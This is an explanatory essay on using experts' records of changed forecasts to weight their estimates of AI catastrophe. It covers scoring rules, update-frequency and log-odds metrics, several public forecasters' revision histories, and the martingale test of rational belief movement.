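# Using records of belief revision to weight expert views on AI risk

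## Why a history of changed forecasts might matter

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and serious forecasters of world events often estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Their estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) discusses a study in which a worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. An official or donor deciding this year how much to spend on AI safety cannot wait until 2100 to see which group was right, and waiting a few years may not help much either. Karger, whose Forecasting Research Institute ran the study, said that resolving even the best short-term question the two groups had would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point, on average, by 2030.

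When experts disagree, people usually ask who has been right before, but nobody has a track record on AI catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as the most important weakness of expert surveys about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

One proposed substitute is the expert's history of changing forecasts. Someone who put the risk at 10% a few years ago and puts it at 20% now has left dated forecasts that anyone can read today. People disagree about whether this record is evidence of anything, and those who think it is disagree about whether revisions should raise or lower the weight given to the expert's view.

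### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to a question that will have a clear answer by a known date, such as whether Angela Merkel would win the 2013 German election. Public statements about AI often don't meet this standard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from well-known researchers and warns that many give no timeframe, and that "doom" means extinction to some and permanent disempowerment to others.

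A single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong, because events that deserve an 80% chance still fail to happen one time in five. Forecasting researchers therefore use a score that depends on how much probability the forecaster placed on the correct answer. The standard one is the Brier score. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, define it for a yes-or-no question as

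Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to whichever answer turned out to be correct. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Take a forecast of 80%. If the event happens, f is 0.8 and the score is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. If it does not happen, the forecaster had put only 20% on the correct answer, and the score is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way.

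Because the score squares each error, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32, where lower is better. Reporting 100% to sound decisive gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.40, and hedging down to 60% also gives 0.40.

A single score is still mostly luck. A track record, meaning a person's measured accuracy over many resolved questions, takes time to build even under good conditions. Atanasov and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that ran a forecasting tournament for a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Each season had more than 100 questions and lasted nine or ten months. People chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the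 same question to prevent anyone from looking skilled by picking easy ones.

AI catastrophe is very far from meeting those conditions, because it is a single question that stays open for most of a century. Even its resolution may provide little evidence about which experts forecast better. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, an expert who said 1% will have a better Brier score than one who said 10%, but both expected that outcome. The first gave it a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.1 to 1.

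In the meantime a reader has to combine the forecasts somehow. Giving an expert more weight means letting that expert's number influence the combined forecast more. If one expert says 2% and another says 20%, a plain average is 11%. A reader who trusts the first expert three times as much uses weights of 75% and 25%, and gets 6.5%. The method of combining forecasts can change the result a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but the mean, which weights every answer equally, was more than three times as high, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

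Past accuracy is the natural basis for weighting expert views, and it often works. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier research in which weighting people by past performance improved combined forecasts enough to beat prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. They also cite a 2005 study by Chen and colleagues that found no benefit.

### How an outsider can judge experts

This reader faces what Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called the novice/2-expert problem, in which two experts contradict each other and a novice with no opinion worth relying on in the field must decide which of them to believe more. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) describes two approaches. The novice can try to settle the issue personally, which is close to hopeless given the experts' advantage in training, or can try to judge how reliable the experts are. Goldman took the second approach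 and asked what evidence a novice could get, though the 2024 paper doubts that this approach reliably helps.

Goldman began with the experts' own arguments. A novice usually cannot check the premises of a technical argument or tell how strongly they support the conclusion. The novice may still notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counted this as a sign of greater expertise, though an uncertain one, because a polished debater can give the same impression.

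Agreement from other experts can also help, but only if they reached their views somewhat independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. Learning that this expert believes it doubles the odds that it is true. A second expert, equally reliable and fully independent, doubles the odds again. Experts who merely repeat the first leave the odds unchanged, however many there are, because they would repeat the first expert's view whether it was true or false. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, worried about a similar problem in the AI risk community, where a few prominent people's estimates may spread through "deference cascades".

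Goldman treated credentials and ratings as another form of agreement among experts, since an institution certifies people who have mastered what it already considers fundamental. Outsiders can often see interests and biases more easily, though a bias shared by a whole field is much harder to spot. Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

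That leaves track records, which Goldman thought "may provide the novice's best source of evidence". He argued that a novice who cannot judge a claim when it is made may be able to check it later. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some knowledge that others lack. Goldman admitted that novices only occasionally get to see such records; a juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

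Goldman's list, which was not presented as complete, does not include a history of changed forecasts. Such a history is appealing because a novice can easily see that an expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 10% last year to 50% now, even though the novice can't judge today whether the catastrophe will happen. But before the reader can use that change to judge the expert's accuracy, someone has to show, on questions that have resolved, that people who revise their forecasts in a certain way are also more accurate. The reader then has to assume that this link holds for a very different kind of question.

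Atanasov and colleagues worked on the first step with cases like the second in mind. They noted that newly hired political or financial analysts have no record yet, and that questions about the effects of climate change or the emergence of disruptive technologies resolve only far in the future. Pavel Atanasov gave a more practical reason in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*. Accuracy was the gold standard for finding talent, but measuring it took at least nine months of results, so the team looked for earlier clues. They found that the most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps. They surmise that such patterns will be most useful where other information is scarce.

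### What a change of mind is evidence of

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has said that people who are right a lot often change their minds. New evidence keeps arriving, and although it can cancel out, a forecaster whose number never moves may well be ignoring it. Psychologists have long described people who keep their first estimate despite evidence that it was wrong, or who look mainly for information that fits what they already think. Someone who visibly changes a forecast has at least avoided the worst of these habits. Garfinkel applied the idea to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who was publicly rather dismissive of AI risk, came to take it seriously, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong to dismiss it. Garfinkel suggested counting this in favour of Karnofsky's future judgment. By the same reasoning, a pioneer who was alarmed from the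 start has given less evidence of an open mind.

A large change in a forecast can also be a reason to doubt the forecaster. Unless something important happened in between, a person who goes from 10% to 50% made a bad forecast at least once, and the same habits of thought produced both numbers. Atanasov and colleagues describe a small update as "a vote of confidence in one's previous forecast". By that reasoning, a large update shows a lack of confidence in it. Atanasov points out that a sudden reversal can come from giving too much importance to whatever is newest or easiest to remember, rather than from openness. Job candidates who are asked about a time they changed their mind tend to describe a moment of revelation, and he doubts that good forecasters usually work that way.

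Garfinkel's main target was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to develop the argument that AI could kill everyone, and who by 2022 was writing as though this were nearly certain. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably cause human extinction. In 2001 he expected a small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Both forecasts failed. Garfinkel took them as signs of a tendency towards dramatic and overconfident prediction, made worse because Yudkowsky had not, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken the misses into account. The evidence is limited. Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked, noted that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the first forecast, and later conceded that the post had not done enough to support its overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky.

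The researcher Richard Ngo objected to the method itself. Ngo wrote that for someone breaking new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that people who never make bold claims leave no embarrassing mistakes to find. Ngo thought it better to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still give the corrected view considerable weight. The objection also applies to revision histories, because an expert who rarely publishes a numerical forecast will rarely have to revise one in public.

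A jump from 10% to 50% may show both that a forecaster responds to evidence and that the original 10% rested on very little of it. Atanasov and colleagues make a similar point about whole fields. Some traditional medicine has kept its dietary advice for centuries, which suggests that nobody has been taking in new knowledge. Modern nutritional science has swung widely on the relative dangers of saturated fat and sugar, which they take as a hint that solid evidence is scarce.

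Some people would ignore the history altogether and look only at the present forecast and the reasons for it. Yudkowsky had laid out the logic for this years earlier, in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). In the essay's example, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night matters only through the sprinkler. An expert's belief is evidence in the same indirect way, since the truth of a claim gives rise to good arguments and the arguments persuade experts. For a listener who has the whole argument,

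P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

A history of changed forecasts is one more fact about the speaker, so it should drop out as well.

This is right for a listener who can follow every step, which Yudkowsky acknowledged is a demanding condition. Without the technical knowledge, he wrote, the arguments are "just impressive noises". Even a listener who has that knowledge is less likely than an expert to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps rest on intuitions that take decades to acquire. One commenter added that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky gave global warming as a case where the advice fails, because so many observations bear on it that someone checking them alone would do worse than someone choosing whom to trust. Arguments about AI risk are long and contested, and a fair amount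 of them rests on hunches about systems that do not exist yet. Most readers can assess some of the reasoning but must take the rest on trust, and there the history of the person they are trusting could still matter.

### Experts A, B and C

Three hypothetical experts answer the same question about an AI catastrophe, with the same definition and deadline, and all start at 10%.

| Expert | Successive forecasts | Latest forecast |
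|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 12%, 15%, 18%, 20% | 20% |
| B | 10%, 50%, 20% | 20% |
| C | 10% each time | 10% |

A and B now give the same forecast, so a reader who looks only at present forecasts and finds their reasons equally good has no cause to prefer one to the other. B's forecast has changed the most, which could make B the most responsive of the three or the least reliable. C's forecast has not changed, either because it was well judged at the start or because C has not responded to later evidence. With equal weights, the three latest forecasts average about 17%. Putting all the weight on C gives 10%, and putting it all on A or B gives 20%. A reader who cares about the difference has to decide who deserves the most weight decades before anyone can score these forecasts.

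## Building and measuring a record of changed forecasts

Unlike experts A, B and C, who have complete rows of figures, real experts leave interviews, blog posts and survey answers scattered over a decade, with the question worded a little differently each time. An analyst has to turn this material into forecast streams before comparing the experts' histories. A forecast stream is the dated sequence of probabilities that one person gives for one fixed question.

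### From public statements to a forecast stream

The best entries are forecasts written down when they were made, so that nobody has to rely on memory for what they were. On 13 December 2024, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra registered predictions for the end of 2025 in a survey, and later scored them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra had somewhat overestimated AI's performance on benchmarks and greatly underestimated AI revenue.

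Most records are less complete. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027. Their group, the AI Futures Project, later published a history of two members' forecasts, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Most entries have a date, a figure and a quotation or a reason. Where the group could find no figure, as for Daniel Kokotajlo from 2013 to 2017, it wrote "Unknown". Some figures are guesses. For example, in 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. From this the group inferred a median of about 2070, the year by which he would have put the chance at 50%.

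The next step is to settle on one fixed question, which rules out much of what people say about AI "timelines". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things the word can refer to, from the date when an AI system has certain abilities to the date when everyone is dead. One of them is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Definitions matter within each of these too. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

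The same forecast can also be summarized by different figures. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but his median was already 2028. Some news articles later compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made his change of view look larger than it was. Others attributed to Kokotajlo a date from the group's website, which at the time used his colleague Eli Lifland's settings. A model's output may also differ from its builder's forecast. In April 2025 the group's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that codes better than any human, while Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because he thought the models might be wrong.

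A forecast's deadline can move without anyone noticing. Someone who says in 2025 that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening "within ten years", and repeats this in 2026, has made one forecast that runs through 2035 and another that runs through 2036.

A forecast can seem to change when only its conditions have changed. Suppose an expert sees a 50% chance that someone builds superhuman AI this century, and a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe if built. The overall risk is 10%. If one interviewer asks for the overall risk and the next asks how dangerous such an AI would be if built, the expert will answer 10% and then 20%, and a careless reader will record a doubling. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. It admitted that it had not thought much about the assumption before, and that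 some members had already been making it while the group's supporting documents implied the opposite.

Some striking statements do not belong in any stream. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on an assumption to which Cotra may or may not give much weight. Other conditional statements should have their own stream. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Anyone recording that figure has to record the condition with it.

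If the question has changed and the old answer can't be converted, it is safest to end one stream and start another. A period of silence should be recorded as a gap, because an expert who says nothing about AI risk for three years may have stopped thinking about it or privately changed their mind. Atanasov and colleagues counted a confirmation only when a forecaster re-entered the previous number. Their tournament did carry each forecast forward daily for scoring, but this was reasonable because forecasters knew the rule and could update whenever they liked.

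### Frequency, magnitude and confirmation

Suppose a stream contains n forecasts, p₁ to pₙ. After the first one, u of them differ from the forecast just before and c repeat it, so n = 1 + u + c. The three measures that Atanasov and colleagues used are then

frequency = 1 + u

magnitude = (|p₂ − p₁| + |p₃ − p₂| + … + |pₙ − pₙ₋₁|) / u

confirmation rate = c / n

In the researchers' example, a forecaster estimates the probability that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by a certain date. The forecaster says 25%, re-enters 25%, goes up to 45% and then drops to 9%. Frequency is 3, because the repeated 25% does not count. The two updates are 20 and 36 percentage points, so magnitude, their average, is 28 points. One of the four forecasts was a confirmation, so the confirmation rate is 25%. For someone who answers many questions, the researchers calculate magnitude for each question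 and then average the results.

If expert C answered five times, as A did, the three hypothetical experts come out like this:

| Expert | Forecasts | Frequency | Magnitude | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 12%, 15%, 18%, 20% | 5 | 2.5 points | 0% |
| B | 10%, 50%, 20% | 3 | 35 points | 0% |
| C | 10% five times | 1 | missing | 80% |

C's magnitude is missing, not zero, because C made no updates to average. A zero would rank C as the most cautious updater of the three, ahead of A, who revised the forecast four times. Atanasov and colleagues likewise treated magnitude as missing for anyone who made only one forecast on a question.

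These numbers depend on how often A and B are asked for forecasts. If journalists had interviewed them only at the beginning and the end, both would show a single move from 10% to 20%, with a frequency of 2 and a magnitude of 10 points. The record would have missed both B's move to 50% and A's gradual climb. The tournament data are also much more extensive than anything available on AI catastrophe. Atanasov and colleagues studied only forecasters who had updated on at least ten questions, while B's 35 points come from two updates to one question, so one odd week in the middle could account for the whole result.

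### Small probabilities and log-odds

Magnitude is measured in percentage points, which hides large relative changes when probabilities are low. An expert who goes from 0.1% to 1% has moved by 0.9 points, while one who goes from 50% to 51% has moved by a full point. By this measure the second expert changed more, even though the first now thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely as before. This matters here because many forecasts of AI catastrophe are a few percent or less.

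Log-odds deal with the problem. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The distance between two forecasts p and q is the difference between the natural logarithms of their odds:

log-odds distance = |ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))|

The distance between two forecasts is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds changed. Moving from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 10, a distance of 2.31, while moving from 50% to 51% multiplies them by about 1.04, a distance of 0.04. For someone who updates by Bayes' rule, the factor by which the odds change is also the strength of the evidence, so an expert going from 0.1% to 1% would need evidence about ten times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

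A's four updates have an average distance of 0.20 in log-odds, so a typical update multiplies the odds by about 1.2. B first multiplies the odds by nine and then divides them by four, for an average distance of 1.79, or a typical factor of six. B's average update is 14 times A's in percentage points but only about nine times A's in log-odds, because A's small steps started from a low probability.

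Log-odds can exaggerate changes between very small probabilities. The distance from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand is 2.30, almost the same as from 0.1% to 1%, though many people who give such figures mean little more than "very unlikely". Any change to or from 0% or 100% is infinite. It seems sensible to report both measures and to be suspicious when they disagree. Neither works on median arrival dates, which have to be compared in years unless the forecaster also gives a probability for a fixed date.

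### Five real records

A person who changes their mind about AI may have changed the probability they give to a catastrophe, the date when they expect some capability, or their view of how harm would come about. Any of these can change without the others. For example, someone may expect superhuman AI ten years sooner but think it no more dangerous than before. An expert could also keep their estimate of catastrophe at 10% while moving from 8% for human misuse and 2% for an AI takeover to 2% and 8%. A record of only the overall probability would not show this large change.

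Joe Carlsmith's revision is the clearest example of a changed probability of catastrophe. In April 2021 Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a report that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The event, deadline and mechanism of harm all stayed the same, which is rare. Because he gave only a lower bound for the new estimate, the update was at least 5 percentage points, or at least 0.75 in log-odds. Carlsmith has since written that he gives less weight to his gut feeling, which was more sceptical about the danger than his explicit reasoning.

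A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might explain why Carlsmith's first estimate was as low as 5%. If so, part of the change was in what he felt able to publish. This is hard to check. Atanasov and colleagues treated tournament forecasts as a fair proxy for beliefs, partly because the Brier score rewards honesty, but nobody scores public reports that way.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, mainly changed his view of when advanced AI would arrive. In March 2023 he told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. In May, having left Google, he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. A few days later he gave a new range of 5 to 20 years. His main reason was that digital systems might learn better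 than brains, because many copies can share what each of them learns. Hinton gave his old view from memory in both the CBS and Times interviews, and the range he remembered changed within weeks, so the size of the update is uncertain. In December 2024 he told the BBC that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years, which needs a separate stream because it is a probability of catastrophe, not an arrival date.

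Cotra's revisions concern capabilities. A 2020 report by Cotra put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it up to about 2040. A more recent revision is easier to measure because its deadline is close. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast from 14 January 2026 about time horizons. A time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes about half the time. Cotra had guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later Cotra's guess was over 100 hours.

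Cotra revised the forecast because of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours in February, compared with about five for the best model when Cotra made the forecast. The measurement was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the fact that the model had solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and on other examples of AI agents completing very large programming jobs. The revision is not direct evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

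The AI Futures Project's history is detailed enough to measure. It has 15 dated entries for Kokotajlo's AGI median between 2018 and January 2026. Counting a bare year as the middle of that year, as the group does, his frequency is 9, with six confirmations, and his average update is 5.8 years. That average is misleading because 40 of the 46 years of total movement come from the first two updates, which took him from 2070 to 2050 and then to 2030. The remaining six updates average 1.1 years. The 2070 and 2050 figures are the group's own conversions from probabilities for 2040, and the 2030 figure was originally a forecast of the point of no return.

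Lifland's record shows that forecasters can forget why they changed their forecasts. His median moved from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, and he writes that he forgets exactly why, though GPT-4 probably had something to do with it. The half-year convention also produces an apparent update. Lifland's figure was 2035 in November 2025 and January 2035 two months later. This moves his forecast half a year earlier on the group's graph, but he may only have given a more precise answer.

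Both men moved their forecasts later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median reached December 2030 as progress fell behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved the medians for full coding automation earlier, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

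The largest recent change came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. These forecasts all give arrival dates, but for several different milestones, so combining them into one series would create apparent changes that nobody made.

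Three days later, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, announced that he had changed his mind, though his views had been shifting for about three months. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, he had suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He says that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He had watched AI go from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, and he argues that AI research suits the same abilities because it rewards patient work on well-defined problems. He also cites METR's findings at Anthropic.

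Patel gave no probability for the new date, and the 2025 figure was for AGI, so nobody can calculate the size of the change in percentage points or log-odds. He defended the view again on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), which counts as a confirmation. His change, like most of Kokotajlo's, is about when AI will have certain capabilities, so a reader who records it as a rise in the probability of catastrophe is adding their own opinion.

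### Which changes get recorded

These five records can't be used to estimate how often experts change their minds, because the changes are part of the reason people know about most of the records. Suppose 10 out of 100 experts make a large revision in some year and the other 90 make a small one. If the press reports eight of the large revisions and three of the small ones, a reader sees 11 revisions, of which 73% are large, when the true share is 10%.

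In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates, and the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror ran headlines about the change. In 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his probability that AI would outperform top experts by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%, and a reader asked about it in a comment on the project's blog. A historian working from newspapers would find the first change but miss the second, and would conclude that Kokotajlo revises his forecasts rarely and by large amounts.

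Small disappointments can enter the record if a forecaster writes them up, but most experts don't write a post when nothing dramatic happens. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explained an update after a year in which AI had improved somewhat faster than its historical rate but without the very large jumps that had seemed possible.

A single event can also lead many experts to change their forecasts at once. Mowshowitz collected several people's updates after the METR report and complained that many of them should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing. If so, the recorded dates reflect when a persuasive report came out, and the experts may have been slow to respond to the earlier evidence.

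People who publish numbers are at a further disadvantage. Kokotajlo's frequency of 9 partly reflects his habit of giving dates, and his group now plans to update every quarter. Someone who has said since 2018 that AGI is "a long way off" could have moved from 2100 to 2045 without leaving a record. Tournament forecasters could all update on the same website at any time, so differences in frequency mostly came from the forecasters. For public experts, a fairer comparison would include only people who answered the same question on the same dates, or at least show how many chances each person had to give a new figure. Someone who revised two times out of three has a lower frequency than someone who revised four times out of 20, but was much more willing to change the forecast when asked.

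## How much a rational forecaster's probabilities can move

A count of revisions does not show whether an expert had good reason for them. A novice can't judge that directly without knowing how far the evidence should have moved the forecast. But a novice can make a limited check using only the forecast probabilities, because probability theory limits how much a rational person can expect their own forecast to change.

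### Today's forecast as an average of later ones

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and is waiting for a safety report. There is a 25% chance that the report will be alarming, which would raise the forecast to 25%, and a 75% chance that it will be reassuring, which would lower it to 5%. The average of the two later forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%, the same as today's forecast. If the average were 14%, the forecaster would already have reason to say 14%. For any claim H and possible evidence E,

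P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

A rational person's probabilities form a martingale, which means that the expected next value always equals the present value. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates this with witch trials. Spee, a confessor to many accused witches, saw that courts took a woman's flight as proof of guilt, but if she stayed, they concluded that the devil had detained her. The two outcomes cannot both raise the probability of guilt, because the expected later probability would then be higher than the present one.

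A rational forecaster's probability need not be equally likely to rise and to fall. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) compares two theories about a coin, that it is fair and that its bias could be anything. Both theories start at 50%, and five heads in a row raise the second to 84%. The next toss then has an 80% chance of landing heads, which would raise the second theory's probability to 90%, and a 20% chance of landing tails, which would lower it to 60%. Weighted by their chances, the rise and the fall cancel exactly, so the expected probability after the toss is still 84%.

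These averages use the forecaster's own probabilities. Someone who already knew the answer would expect the forecast to move towards it. In an example from Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, two rival models start at 50%. After the data arrive, the first model's probability will average 60% if it is true and 40% if it is false. The forecaster doesn't know which model is true, and so expects 50%.

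### Movement and uncertainty reduction

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin built a test on this property that compares movement with uncertainty reduction. Movement is the sum of the squared changes from each forecast to the next. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so it is 0.25 when the forecast is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in uncertainty from the first forecast to the last. For a rational forecaster, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. The intuition is that people should change their minds only when they learn something, and learning should on average leave them more certain.

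The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the present forecast and q the next one. For this single step,

movement − uncertainty reduction

= (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)]

= 2p² − 2pq − p + q

= (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, so 2p − 1 is fixed. The average value of q is p by the martingale property, so p − q averages zero, and so does the product (2p − 1)(p − q). The same holds for every later step, and adding the steps gives the result for the stream. The difference between the two quantities is called excess movement. It is positive when a forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away.

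If the question resolves, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected movement over the whole stream is p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with an observer who forecasts the chance that two fair coins, tossed one after the other, both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%.

| Tosses | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
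| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which is 1/4 × 3/4. An observer who saw both coins at once would go to 100% a quarter of the time, a movement of 9/16, and otherwise to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The average is again 3/16. The way the evidence arrives affects the movement in each case but not the average.

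This limit holds only because the changes are squared. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Kwa imagines a forecast that starts at 50% and goes up or down by one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. That takes 2,500 steps on average, for a total of 2,500 points. With 10-point steps, it takes an average of 25 steps, for a total of 250 points. Movement, the sum of the squared changes, has an expected value of 0.25 in both cases. Measures based on absolute distances, such as update magnitude, have no comparable limit, because a rational forecaster who takes small enough steps can cover almost any distance.

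### Experts A, B and C

For the three hypothetical experts, the calculation gives these results:

| Expert | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0026 | −0.07 | 0.0726 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.32 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B both went from 10% to 20%, which raised their uncertainty from 0.09 to 0.16, so their uncertainty reduction is negative. Nearly all of A's excess comes from this rise in uncertainty, because the squares of the four small updates add up to very little. A direct move from 10% to 20% would have given a slightly larger excess of 0.08.

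B's excess comes entirely from the first update. By the one-step formula, the rise from 10% to 50% contributes (0.2 − 1) × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.32. The fall from 50% to 20% contributes (1 − 1) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0, because it adds 0.09 to both movement and uncertainty reduction. B's excess would be the same if the probability had stayed at 50% or risen to 90%.

This is a serious limitation, because B's reversal is the part of the record a reader would most like to judge. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test never detects an error in updating from 50%. Someone who always went from 50% to 75% would pass it, despite plainly violating the martingale property. They think a test of whether successive changes tend to reverse each other would probably work better for an overreaction that the forecaster corrects in the next period.

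C's zero does not show good judgment either. A person who ignores a piece of evidence makes the same forecasts as a rational person who never saw it, so both get the same result on the test. Someone who updates perfectly on a mistaken picture of the world can also pass, because the test checks whether forecasts are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate.

### How little one record proves

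Excess movement averages zero for rational forecasters, but it is rarely zero in any one record. If a rational forecaster starts at 10% and learns the answer in a single step, the forecast falls to 0% nine times out of ten, for an excess of −0.08, and jumps to 100% one time in ten, for an excess of 0.72. A positive figure like B's is therefore not suspicious in itself.

Expected movement limits how often large movements can happen. For a forecaster who starts at 10%, expected movement is 0.09 if the question resolves and less if some uncertainty remains. Because movement is never negative, reaching 0.25 more than 36% of the time would push the average above 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09. A rational forecaster therefore has at most a 36% chance of moving as much as B did. The actual chance depends on what evidence the forecaster expected.

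By a similar argument, a rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%. A forecaster at 50% believes the event is as likely as not, so a higher chance of getting there would put the starting probability above 10%. The chance can be as high as 20% if, for example, the forecaster is waiting for a report that will send the forecast either to 50% or to zero. From 50%, the chance of falling to 20% is at most 62.5%, since the remaining cases must bring the average back up to 50% and no forecast can exceed 100%. A rational forecaster can therefore have up to a 0.2 × 0.625 = 12.5% chance of following B's whole path.

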